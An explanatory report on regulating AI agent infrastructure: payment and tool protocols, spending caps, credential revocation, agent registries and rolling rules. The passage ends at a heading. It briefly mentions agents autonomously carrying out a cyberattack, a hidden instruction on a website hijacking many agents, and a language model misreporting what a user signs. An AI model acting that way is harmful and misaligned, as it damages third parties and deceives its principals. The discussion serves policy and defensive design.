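# Experimental regulation of AI agent infrastructure: sandboxes and rolling rules

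## What is agent infrastructure, and what makes regulation experimental?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in the world, such as buying goods or moving data, on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that answers for it. Agents now deal with one another as well as with people and websites, which requires shared identifiers, message formats, payment limits and registries. Experimental regulation is one way to govern this infrastructure. Regulators issue openly provisional rules, allow them to differ from place to place, collect the results and revise the rules.

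### What one purchase relies on

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order supplies, and the agent needs Saturday's weather forecast to decide how much flour to buy. Another firm's agent sells forecasts for a few cents each, and nobody at either firm watches the sale. The selling agent needs a way to verify the buying agent's identity and whom it acts for. It also needs proof that the bakery has authorized its agent to pay. Both agents have to use the same message format so that each can read the other's offers. Someone has to keep a log in case the two firms later dispute what their agents agreed. If a fault or a trick makes the bakery's agent buy the same forecast ten thousand times, the bakery needs a way to undo the payments.

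Companies already sell services that let agents make purchases like the one above. Mastercard launched one in June 2026 that lets agents transact with each other, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). By October, Mastercard's head of product was calling the sudden arrival of personal agents a "turning point" for this sort of commerce, according to Roberts (2026) in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, though the company has an interest in that claim.

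*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with each other, with people and with institutions. The definition excludes whatever an agent needs merely to run, such as its memory or rented computing power. It also excludes training. Chan and colleagues compare training to driving lessons, which change the driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the road. Training an agent to behave well helps, but the bakery cannot retrain the forecast seller's agent and has no easy way of knowing how well anyone else trained it.

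Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions, and the parts of the bakery's purchase fall under them fairly neatly.

Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its principal or some other party. An agent is not a legal entity, so the forecast seller cannot sue it and has to claim damages from a person or a company. One tool for attribution is an agent ID, an identifier that links an agent's actions to a record of the agent and its principal. The record need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the bakery's name and release it only on legal grounds, much as internet providers can share information about their users in response to a criminal investigation.

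The interaction function covers the dealings themselves. It includes the shared message format and separate channels for agent traffic, which a service can shut during an attack without locking out its human customers. It also includes oversight layers, which detect when an agent's action needs outside attention and let a person or another system step in. Commitment devices help agents rely on each other's promises. In escrow, for example, a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do.

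Response means detecting harmful actions and remedying them, through incident reports and through rollbacks that void or reverse what an agent did. Chan and colleagues point out that easy rollbacks give developers and users less reason to prevent mistakes, and that merchants cannot predict demand when orders may be reversed after the sale.

None of this infrastructure determines who should pay when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues describe it as a platform for policies and norms, so someone still has to make the policies.

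### Why the numbers matter

Much of that policy takes the form of numbers. A technical parameter is a setting of agent infrastructure that someone can state exactly. The bakery's purchase involves at least three:

- a spending cap, say €20, above which the agent must ask its principal before paying;
- the lifetime of the credential that proves the agent's authority, say 24 hours;
- the time that the issuer has to revoke the credential after the bakery reports it stolen, say ten minutes.

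These figures are invented, and each could reasonably be ten times larger or smaller. A low cap limits what a hijacked agent can spend, but it also sends the baker more approval requests. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore alerts that come too often, and a cap doesn't protect a baker who approves every request without reading it. A long-lived credential needs renewing less often, but it gives a thief more time to use it, and what it certifies about the agent's behaviour may go out of date while the agent is still running. Fast revocation stops a thief sooner but leaves the issuer less time to check whether the theft report was filed fraudulently by someone who wanted the bakery cut off.

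The right values depend on how often agents make mistakes, what thieves try and how attentive principals are. Engineers cannot work these out by reasoning alone, and all of them change as the agents improve. This is the main reason to think that experiment might suit the question.

### The regulator's timing problem

A regulator who waits until the right number is clearer faces the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980 in his work on the social control of technology. While a technology is young, a regulator could still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

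Chan and colleagues apply an example from the internet to agents. Networks use a common standard, the Border Gateway Protocol, to share which addresses they can reach, but any network can announce a route that it does not have. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. Engineers have since produced a version of the protocol in which announcements can be verified, but networks have been slow to adopt it. A network that leaves a common protocol can lose traffic, and it may not benefit until enough others have switched.

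A parameter is easier to change than a protocol. Raising the bakery's cap may take one line in a settings file, so the late half of the dilemma, when change is difficult, is less severe for parameters. But a parameter can still become hard to change once others rely on it. If insurers price fraud cover on the assumption of a €20 cap, or sellers build their checks around a 24-hour credential, one firm may no longer be able to change those numbers alone.

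Collingridge's own remedy was to favour decisions that people can correct later. Genus and Stirling complain that his readers often reduce this to monitoring and repair. He also wanted society to keep several technical options alive, because relying on one removes the freedom to switch. And he wanted to shift control away from incumbent interests, an aim that is easy to overlook when discussing settings files.

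### The elements of an experimental rule

Revision and variety, the two halves of Collingridge's remedy, also appear in experimentalist governance, a theory developed mainly by the legal scholar Charles Sabel and his co-authors. In *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) define it as an arrangement in which central and local bodies set provisional common goals and measures of progress. Local bodies may pursue the goals in their own way. In exchange, they must report regularly and join a peer review that compares their results with those of others pursuing the same goals by different means. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in response.

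For a technical parameter, experimental regulation has four elements: a provisional rule, permitted local variation, compulsory reporting and compulsory review. A regulator might set the spending cap at €20 for a trial period of twelve months. A payment network or a region could apply a different figure if it gave its reasons. Every network and region would have to report fraud losses, mistaken purchases and the share of requests that principals approved within a second or two. At the end of the year, the regulator would have to compare the reports and keep, change or drop the cap.

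The elements depend on each other. If everyone applies the same cap, the reports allow comparison only with the past. If rules vary but no one reports the results, nobody learns from the differences. A provisional rule that no one has to revisit works like any other rule. The experience of New South Wales, Australia, suggests that even a duty to revisit rules may not be enough. The state's law requires the government to remake or repeal regulations regularly, yet the average piece of legislation there has gone unchanged for more than 20 years, according to the NSW Productivity and Equality Commission's *Smarter regulation through experiments* (2025). The commission cites 350 surviving references to the "facsimile" and 27 to the "telegram".

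Regulators have more often run narrower experiments. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) defines an experimental legal regime as a temporary instrument that tests a new policy or legal solution on a limited area or group. The regulatory sandbox is a recent variety in which firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and sometimes relief from rules. Ranchordás distinguishes the two because an experimental regulation changes the law for a representative part of the population, while a sandbox treats a few selected firms differently. A sandbox may also leave every rule unchanged and offer only advice.

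### Two senses of "experiment"

People who call such schemes experiments may use the word in a weak sense, to mean trying something new under supervision and seeing how it goes. In the strong sense, an experiment compares alternatives under controlled conditions, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the difference in rules.

In Ranchordás's example of the strong sense, lawmakers let drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h on certain motorways, at weekends and for a fixed period, and then compare traffic flow and air quality with roads where the old limit still holds. The equivalent for agents would be to randomly assign half of merchants a €20 cap and the rest a €50 cap, and then compare their losses. Random assignment matters because, apart from the cap, the two groups then differ only by chance.

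The weak sense is far more common in practice. *Policy experimentation* (Huitema, Jordan and colleagues, 2018) reports that McFadgen and Huitema examined 180 projects that Dutch water managers regarded as experiments and found that only 14 contained a theory of what the intervention was supposed to do. In 2019, France's Council of State, which advises the government and is the country's highest administrative court, reviewed two decades of French legal experiments. Ranchordás reports that it found contradictory objectives, badly constructed samples and measures that went nationwide before anybody had evaluated them. Some "experiments" served to support decisions that officials had already made.

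The NSW Productivity and Equality Commission objects that the usual definition of a regulatory experiment, a trial that generates evidence for regulators, leaves out comparison. Its own definition requires a test against existing or possible alternatives. This is stricter than the usual definition but less strict than the strong sense, because it allows before-and-after studies. If fraud falls in the year after a regulator lowers the cap, the lower cap may be the cause, but so may something else, such as the arrest of a gang.

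An experiment that falls outside the strong sense is not necessarily sloppy science. Ansell and Bartenberger (2016), in *Varieties of experimentalism*, distinguish controlled, Darwinian and generative logics of experiment, and hold that each has its own strengths and weaknesses. As Huitema and colleagues explain, Darwinian experimentation encourages many divergent approaches at once, while generative experimentation takes one innovation and keeps improving it based on experience. The four elements above combine these two logics, since local variation supplies the divergent approaches and review supplies the improvement.

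They do not supply experimental control. If regions choose their own caps, a region with little fraud may choose a high one. When it reports little fraud a year later, the high cap will look harmless, but another region that copies it could lose a great deal of money. Even with accurate reports, the comparison would be misleading because the regions differed before either chose a cap.

Some scholars have also long doubted whether controlled experiments suit public policy at all. Huitema and colleagues cite the political scientists Bobrow and Dryzek, who thought them appropriate only for a problem that is well structured, fairly static and easy to divide into parts, with agreement on how to judge success. A spending cap is better structured than most policy subjects because it is a single number and accountants can measure the losses. It meets the other conditions less well, because agents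 change within months, fraud that a low cap drives out of one network can move to another, and a merchant who counts lost sales will judge the outcome differently from the bakery.

### How to judge the method

The most basic test of experimental regulation is whether it leads regulators to revise rules. A trial may show that the existing rule is right, but if trials hardly ever lead to a change, the method is hard to distinguish from ordinary regulation.

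The lessons must also be valid, meaning that the results come from the rule rather than the circumstances of the trial, and that they hold outside it. Huitema and colleagues give the example of the policy pilots of Britain's New Labour governments, which received extra resources to improve their chances of success and so showed less about how the same policy would work under ordinary conditions.

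Experimental regulation also raises the question of who influences the outcome and whether that influence is fair. Capture occurs when firms steer a regulator's decisions towards their own interests. Experimental methods require regulators to work closely with the firms they supervise, and Ranchordás notes the risk that public and private interests blur. The bakery also has a stake in the cap, although it takes part in no trial and files no reports.

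Finally, the method needs to scale, meaning that a tested rule or method spreads to more cases, larger populations or other jurisdictions. The need for interoperability, the ability of systems built by different parties to work together, complicates scaling for agents. No single standard for agent payments is likely to win out, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), although rival AI companies were reportedly cooperating on common protocols by November (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). Regulators are supposed to learn from local variation in the rules, but that variation could add to the fragmentation. If the bakery's region allows credentials that last a day and the seller's region accepts only those that expire within an hour, the sale can fail even though both firms obey their own regulators.

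## Which parameters of agent infrastructure could be regulated, and who sets them now?

The bakery's agent relies on several protocols at once. Technology and payment companies wrote nearly all of them, and industry bodies now maintain them. A regulator who wants to change a number, such as an expiry time, must first find out where it is set, because many protocols only provide a field for the number and leave each user or company to fill it in.

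### Reaching tools and other agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, standardizes how agents connect to tools, data and applications. Suppose the bakery keeps its stock records with an online service. Its agent requests a list of the service's tools, then sends a request that names one and gives the details, such as a search for rye flour. Under the current version, dated 28 July 2026, every request also includes the protocol version and the identity of the software that sent it, so any of the service's computers can answer without a record of earlier requests. If a tool needs the baker's permission partway through, such as to delete files, the service returns a question and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer attached. According to release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), a service may send a question only while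 it is handling a request, so users never get unsolicited prompts.

That version of MCP now puts the name of the requested operation in a header. MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), explain in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that this lets a company count and limit requests without reading their contents. A service's list of tools also now includes a time, in milliseconds, for which the agent may keep using a saved copy. The company that runs the service chooses both the request limit and this time.

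Agent2Agent (A2A) covers dealings between agents. The forecast seller's agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The bakery's agent reads the card and sends the seller's agent a task. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, which let the buying agent check cryptographically whose card it is reading. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organizations support A2A, including direct competitors. Huawei already uses the protocol to let its phone assistant pass tasks to agents inside apps.

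### Paying while the baker is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, deals with authority to pay. It relies on mandates, signed digital statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase in the baker's absence has five steps:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as which sellers it may use, which items it may buy and how much it may spend.
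2. A trusted screen shows the baker these conditions and obtains a signature. The screen must run on ordinary fixed code, because a language model might misreport what the baker is signing. The result is a pair of "open" mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, which only this agent can use.
3. The agent finds a forecast, the seller signs the exact offer, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that offer.
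4. The firm that holds the baker's card details checks the payment against the baker's conditions and releases a payment credential. The seller checks the purchase in the same way.
5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts, which either firm can produce in a dispute.

The specification also addresses the fault that made the bakery's agent buy one forecast ten thousand times. An agent may not present another open mandate until it receives notice that the seller or payment firm rejected the last one. But this rule binds the shopping agent, which the specification also treats as a potential attacker.

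AP2 contains few fixed numbers. It recommends, but does not require, that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample mandate in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour. The user chooses the budget. A seller who doubts that an order matches the user's wishes can ask the user to confirm it. Version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so it sets no limit on delegation depth (the number of times agents may pass authority on). It also does not specify how long anyone must keep the receipts.

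### Finding the person behind an agent

A mandate proves that somebody authorized a sale, but it is less useful to a stranger whom the agent harms outside a sale and who needs to know whom to sue. At a workshop in August 2026, twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators worked on this problem. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the resulting design.

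The design uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two sellers cannot match their records on the same customer. The bakery's agent gets an identifier by registering with a third-party registry and naming its principal. Like a licence plate, the identifier reveals little to the forecast seller by itself, but the registry can use it to trace the agent to the bakery if there is good reason.

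The registry also holds a profile of the agent, which lists the underlying AI model and the tests run on it, the agent's principal, what the agent may do, and who approved those permissions. A neutral third party can keep the sensitive parts in escrow.

Checks are optional and tiered. A firm selling a forecast for a few cents might not check identity. A mill taking a €5,000 flour order could confirm that the identifier exists, then check with the registry whether the agent has authority to spend that much. The scheme must also handle agents that people can copy, split or merge, and that may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

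Hadfield and colleagues argue that all this needs no new legislation or government body, because industry could build it from existing and proposed standards. Their motivating case is a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators eventually traced that attack to OpenAI without any such registry. Attackers who conceal their identity are harder to trace, and an optional scheme is weakest against them. An agent whose owner wants to stay hidden can deal with sellers who never ask, and the forecast seller has little reason to ask, since a malicious buyer will mostly harm others.

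### Records, revocation and emergency stops

If the baker disputes a purchase, someone must piece together what happened from several companies' records. The July version of MCP makes these logs easier to join by standardizing the names of the fields used to trace a request across different firms' systems, from the agent to the service and beyond. It does not specify how long to keep the logs, so each company decides within whatever data and tax law applies.

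An issuer can end an agent's authority early by cancelling its credential, but only if sellers check for cancellations. Suppose the issuer takes ten minutes to act on a theft report and sellers refresh their list of valid credentials every thirty minutes. A thief could keep buying for up to forty minutes after the report. If a regulator cut the issuer's time to one minute, the thief would still have up to thirty-one minutes. The refresh interval therefore matters more here than the issuer's response time, which a rule on "revocation time" would naturally target.

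Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* describes "circuit breakers", emergency stops that temporarily restrict many agents at once, as when a stock exchange suspends their trading. They could help where many businesses use the same company's agent to manage inventory, because an attacker could hijack all of those agents together by hiding one malicious instruction on a supplier's website. The US securities regulator standardized circuit breakers for share trading only after the crash of 1987.

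### Ten settings a regulator might change

The table below lists ten parameters. The last three columns are inferences from how the protocols work, because trials have not yet produced this information.

| Parameter | Who sets it today | Can its effects be measured? | Can it be reversed? | Can it differ between places? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential lifetime | The agent's software proposes it and the user approves it | Yes, from losses after theft and tasks that expiry cuts off | Yes, for each new credential | Yes, though sellers elsewhere may refuse long-lived ones |
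| Revocation time | Credential issuers, and sellers through how often they check | Yes, with test cancellations | Yes, at the cost of staff and systems | Partly; thieves will use the slowest place |
| Payment value that needs confirmation | The user, through the budget; sellers and card issuers can also ask | Yes, from fraud, mistaken purchases and hasty approvals | Yes, quickly | Yes, by the payer's location |
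| Open mandates in use at once | The payment protocol's steward | Yes, from duplicate purchases | Only through a new version | Poorly; both sides must apply the same rule |
| Delegation depth | Agent developers; the payment protocol leaves it open | With difficulty, as chains cross companies | Less easily once services depend on long chains | Poorly; one chain can cross several places |
| Log retention | Each company, within general law | Partly; disputes are countable, lost privacy much less so | Only forwards; nobody can restore deleted logs | Yes, but a dispute may need both sides' logs |
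| Request limits | Whoever runs the service | Yes, from outages and refused requests | Yes, within minutes | Yes |
| Identity check for each type of action | Each counterparty | Partly; honest users who give up leave few traces | Yes, except for data already disclosed | Yes, if places recognize each other's identifiers |
| Notice before a feature disappears | The protocol's maintainers | Partly, from how fast users upgrade | Yes, for later features | No, with one specification worldwide |
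| Trigger for an emergency stop | Exchanges and platforms, each for its own service | Seldom, because emergencies are rare | The stop can end, but missed deliveries stay missed | Poorly; activity moves to places without a stop |

Confirmation thresholds, request limits and credential lifetimes seem best suited to experiments because one party can change them without rewriting a protocol, and the effects should show up in payment records or server logs within weeks. Delegation depth and emergency triggers are poor candidates because the harm they are meant to prevent is rare, or spreads across companies that each see only part of it.

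A regulator could also set a ceiling, require that a field exist, or fix only the default, instead of dictating a value. Defaults may matter most for users like the baker, who will probably never open the settings page. Chan worries that companies will set default spending limits too high, because their financial interests can differ from their users'.

Even the measurable parameters depend on data that firms may not collect. Telling a mistaken purchase from one that the baker merely regrets requires a record of what the baker authorized. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the card industry's technical body, is developing a framework to make it available. Until such a framework is in use, a trial of the confirmation threshold could count fraud losses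 fairly well but mistaken purchases only poorly.

### How MCP's maintainers revise it

The stewards of these protocols already revise them, sometimes faster than a public regulator could. The July 2026 version of MCP was the fifth in under two years, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The Tasks feature, which handles work too long for an immediate reply, went through something close to an experiment. The November 2025 version included it and labelled it experimental. Companies used it in production and ran into enough problems that the maintainers redesigned it. In July they moved it out of the core specification into an optional extension, and everyone who had built on the first design had to migrate.

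The maintainers also put the July version as a whole through a trial, locking the draft on 21 May and giving developers ten weeks to try it on real workloads. At the same time, they adopted rules about future changes. A proposal for the core standard cannot become final until the project has a test of whether software follows it. The maintainers must also wait at least twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it.

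In November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a fixed timetable with releases each March and September, the next due on 30 March 2027. New features must be ready two and a half months before a release, and proposals that miss this deadline wait for the following release. In the last month, only critical fixes can go in, and only with a full vote of the Core Maintainers, who help decide which proposals to accept.

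MCP therefore has much of what an experimental rule needs: provisional features, room for variation through optional extensions, and a calendar for revision. But the calendar does not oblige the maintainers to reconsider any particular rule, and MCP has no compulsory reporting. The maintainers learned about Tasks from the developers who used it, and their release notes give no figures on what went wrong. The tests they now require check that software follows the specification, not whether the specification reduces fraud or mistaken purchases.

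Public rule-making differs most in its obligations to outsiders. A US agency must ordinarily publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone, respond to the significant ones and give reasons that a court can review. MCP also lets outsiders take part, and its changelog records the adoption of a formal governance structure in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 2,500 contributors, and newcomers can join a working group without a finished proposal. But these contributors build software. The baker is free to join and almost certainly won't, and no court will require the maintainers to justify a choice that is bad for bakers.

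MCP is voluntary, but its wide use weakens the usual answer to complaints about voluntary standards, which is that companies can decline to adopt them. By July, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

### Where official standards work stands

Formal standards bodies have taken up agent payments and identity, mostly building on companies' work. On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for login standards, announced two working groups on agents and Google's donation of AP2, PPC Land reported. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired the authentication group at its launch, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to the FIDO Alliance. Mastercard and Google supplied the payments group's initial drafts. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* invites members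 to take part, which is narrower than a public consultation. EMVCo has gone a little further by asking for feedback on its draft framework for card payments by agents.

In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) also listed agent identity among the priorities for coming MCP releases, alongside security for large companies.

The main public effort in the United States is the AI Agent Standards Initiative at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was still gathering information in early 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation invited firms in finance, health care and education to listening sessions about the obstacles to using agents. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the answers will inform later standards work, research priorities and possible guidance. Separately, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity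 and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST does not regulate companies, so any resulting standards will be voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Its work could still help an experimental regulator by giving everyone the same definition of a revoked credential or a mistaken purchase.

### Should governments mainly watch?

Chan, also lead author of the paper that defined agent infrastructure, thinks that private firms will supply most of it on their own initiative. People will prefer agents they can control, so developers have reason to offer spending limits, undo functions and permissions that users can withdraw. Website operators want to keep out malicious agents and let in paying ones, so they have reason to build ways to identify agents. Agents are more useful if they can interact with other companies' agents, so developers have reason to agree on protocols.

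The argument is weaker for systemic risks, because hardly anyone chooses an agent based on its effect on the stability of the whole economy. Chan accepts that the case for government is stronger there. Chan also says that private infrastructure might be insecure, favour some agents (for example, by giving them higher request limits) or lock users in.

For now, Chan sees only one clear need for government action, which is giving agents' counterparties a way to verify government IDs. Otherwise, governments should monitor. Consumer protection agencies could test new agents and protocols, and statistical agencies could track where firms use them. If monitoring revealed problems, governments could bring companies together to write standards, then regulate or set up their own institutions.

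Events since then give Chan some support. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A, and by September 2026 Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their agent payment protocols interoperable (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). But they had to do so because the protocols had multiplied.

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) makes the broader criticism that markets build technical tools for agents but neglect the institutions to govern them. Ruan derived 64 institutional functions from the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons and looked for them in OpenClaw, an open network of independently run agents. At most 19% were present, and protocols such as MCP and A2A showed a similar pattern. The figure depends heavily on which functions are listed, and the list includes kinship, which a payment network may not need.

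A better reply to Chan concerns people who never chose the infrastructure. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that a private registry can manage relations only between its members and the parties to a deal. If the bakery's agent floods the booking system of a stranger who belongs to no registry, the bakery's registry owes that person nothing. Competition won't fix this, because the stranger isn't a customer of any registry.

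### Compulsory registration

Hadfield's alternative is a public register of agents, modelled on company registration. A company that does business in a US state must give the state an address where a claimant can serve legal papers, so the claimant doesn't have to find the shareholders. An agent would need a public, durable record linking it to a person or firm accountable for it. If legislators later allowed agents to own property and be sued directly, the register would hold those details too.

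Much of the enforcement would fall to an agent's counterparties. Hadfield would require them to check that the agent's registration is valid, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally work. Cancelling the registration would then act as an off-switch, since nobody could lawfully trade with the agent. Regulators could also use cancellation to enforce technical parameters. For example, an agent whose credentials lasted longer than permitted could lose access to the market without any change to its software.

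Chan's doubts about government-built infrastructure apply here. The state may lack the technical skill, lobbyists may bend the design, and people may avoid a system they suspect of surveillance. A register that every seller consults before every sale could reveal a lot about who trades with whom. Checking an agent's registration also adds a cost, even when the sale is a forecast for a few cents. Strict rules could also push agents towards cryptocurrency, a risk Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss limits on agents' access to payments.

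The most awkward objection to Hadfield's case for compulsory registration is her own work with Hendrycks and Wu, which proposes pseudonymous identifiers that would make agents traceable to their principals without any new law. The two positions are compatible if the voluntary scheme is a first step. Whether a compulsory scheme has to follow depends on how much harm comes from agents that stay outside the voluntary one, which is the kind of evidence Chan wants governments to collect first. But a government cannot easily count agents that carry no identification, so the kind of monitoring Chan proposes may need at least some of the registration that Hadfield wants.

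### Licensed private regulators

Registration does not determine what the numbers should be. For that, Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", an idea developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate. The government sets outcomes and licenses several private regulators. Each regulator works out technical requirements that should achieve the outcomes, and AI companies must sign up with one and follow its requirements. The government checks the results and can suspend the licence of a regulator that falls short.

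Hadfield's examples concern AI models and hiring tools, but the method would also fit payment settings. A government might require that losses from stolen agent credentials stay below a set share of payments. One private regulator could then require firms to revoke stolen credentials within five minutes, while another could allow an hour but set a low spending cap. This resembles the local variation in an experimental rule, except that firms choose their rules by choosing a regulator.

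The closest existing model is FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has a monopoly, but Hadfield wants private regulators to compete, because competition would reward them for inventing cheaper and better methods, and because the government can credibly threaten to close one when others are ready to take its customers.

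Competition also gives private regulators a reason to be lenient, since the firms they supervise pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator risks losing its entire business if the government finds that it has missed its targets, and estimates that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators and may be less likely.

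That answer works for outcomes that show up quickly. Card fraud produces monthly figures, so a government could spot a private regulator whose customers lose too much. But when the risk is a rare disaster, such as one instruction hijacking thousands of agents, a lenient regulator might collect fees for years with a perfect record. Hadfield concedes that the scheme depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators. Where a parameter's effects are hardest to measure, the government would have little evidence for judging the regulators until after a disaster.

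## How are rolling rules meant to work?

A rolling rule is binding but provisional. A public regulator writes it and revises it at set intervals, using reports on how the rule and its alternatives worked. Under Hadfield's approach, by contrast, private regulators would compete for customers and the government would judge their results.

### Where the idea came from

In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) criticized how US agencies wrote safety and environmental standards. An agency would propose to eliminate some risk, and producers would reply that this made production impossible. For example, a builder tethered tightly enough never to fall could not build anything. After a long fight, the two sides would settle on a list of compulsory precautions. Neither side wanted to fight again, so the list usually stayed in force after the conditions that led to it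 had changed.

Under the proposed "rolling best-practice rule", a firm must do at least as well as the best practice the agency currently knows of. In one version, the safest method in use becomes the standard, and other firms get a grace period to adopt or match it. In the other, the agency declares the worst current performance unacceptable, gives the firms at that level time to improve, and raises the minimum as they do.

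Suppose five issuers of agent credentials take 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes to cancel a stolen one. A rising ceiling would require the other four to match the fastest issuer's two minutes within, say, a year. A rising floor would at first require only the slowest to improve. Once it had reached 30 minutes, every issuer still at 30 minutes would have to improve next.

Dorf and Sabel thought that rolling rules would give firms better incentives. Under tradable pollution permits, a firm that cuts emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits, so it profits from keeping its method secret. Under a rolling rule, it gains if its method becomes the standard, because its competitors must then pay to catch up. The same logic applies to hazards that nobody yet knows how to remove. If an agency sets a demanding target for a distant date, firms can all do nothing and later plead that the target was impossible.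 But if the best solution available on that date becomes the standard, each firm has to worry that a rival will find a solution first. Firms could then all hold back only by explicitly colluding, which is illegal and detectable.

That is less reassuring in a market with a few large card networks, which can watch each other's investments without conspiring. Dorf and Sabel also assume that most hazards come from the same faults that cause waste, such as a leaking pipe that both pollutes and loses product. Revocation may be different. An issuer may revoke credentials within two minutes because it doesn't check whether theft reports are genuine, and if every issuer copied it, more honest bakeries would lose their credentials.

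Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen, in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, widened the idea into a "rolling-rule regime". Local groups, which can be as small as neighbours along a stream or a team of factory workers, set their own environmental targets and report their results. Regulators use these reports to reset minimum standards, more ambitious targets and the path from one to the other. Sabel and his co-authors distinguish this from voluntary self-regulation because a central authority still enforces the resulting standards.

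Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, compared experimentalism with its main rival, which they call minimalism and associate with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Minimalists favour cost-benefit analysis, tradable permits and "nudges" such as well-chosen defaults. For agent payments, a minimalist might make payment firms pay for fraud and set a sensible default spending limit that users can change. Sabel and Simon object that such measures depend on officials who already know what they want and can put a price on the risks. Experimentalism is meant for what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody can calculate the odds. That describes new tricks for hijacking agents better than it describes ordinary card fraud, for which the minimalist answer may be simpler and cheaper.

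Sabel and Simon based their optimism about experimentalist regimes on how well the method suits uncertain problems. They wrote that experience with these regimes was mostly limited or little studied, and they do not claim that the regimes have proved better than the alternatives.

### The cycle, step by step

In *Learning from Difference*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2007) found the cycle of provisional goals, local discretion, peer review and revision across the European Union, in fields from electricity to maritime safety. They describe its parts as functions that different institutions can perform in different ways. Several countries could, for example, use the cycle to decide when an AI agent must ask its user before paying.

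Rolling rules begin with provisional goals and measures that regulators, payment firms and users' groups work out together. The goals should leave the means open. In Dorf and Sabel's example, a legislature that wants safer roads should not prescribe a higher drinking age, because some places may do better with driver education. For payments by AI agents, the goal might be "few unauthorized payments and few needless interruptions", and the measures might be fraud losses and the number of confirmations. Requiring a particular confirmation screen would keep firms from trying better ideas.

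Each local unit then chooses its own rule. The unit could be a country, a payment network or a group of merchants. Dorf and Sabel would let local actors help draw the units' boundaries, because those actors are the first to notice when a unit is the wrong size.

Besides reporting figures, each country under peer review has to explain what it did, show that it considered alternatives, and either demonstrate progress or make plausible adjustments. The central body groups comparable countries, helps them agree on measures and publishes the results. Peers do the reviewing because people who do the same job are best placed to recognize a weak explanation.

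Countries that expect to look bad can resist by asking to be compared only with other laggards, or by proposing measures that hide more than they reveal. Dorf and Sabel answer that a few willing participants are enough. Once these publish their results, dissatisfied residents elsewhere can ask why their government does worse, and that government has to join the comparison to defend itself. This works for schools because parents care about them. Hardly anyone will look up a country's confirmation rate, so merchants' associations and consumer groups would have to apply the pressure.

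Regulators can share urgent lessons before the review. Sabel and Simon describe how US nuclear plants report unusual events to their regulator, which warns the other plants. The failure of an unimportant valve at one plant can lead another to inspect the same type of valve where a failure would be serious. Similarly, when a hidden instruction fools the agents on one payment network, a regulator could alert the other networks.

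Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures as well as the rule. If the reports show that users approve most requests within a second, for example, the number of confirmations is a poor measure of how much control users have, and the countries might instead count how many fraudulent payments users refuse. They may also admit new participants whose views turn out to be essential.

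### Why the theory needs a threat

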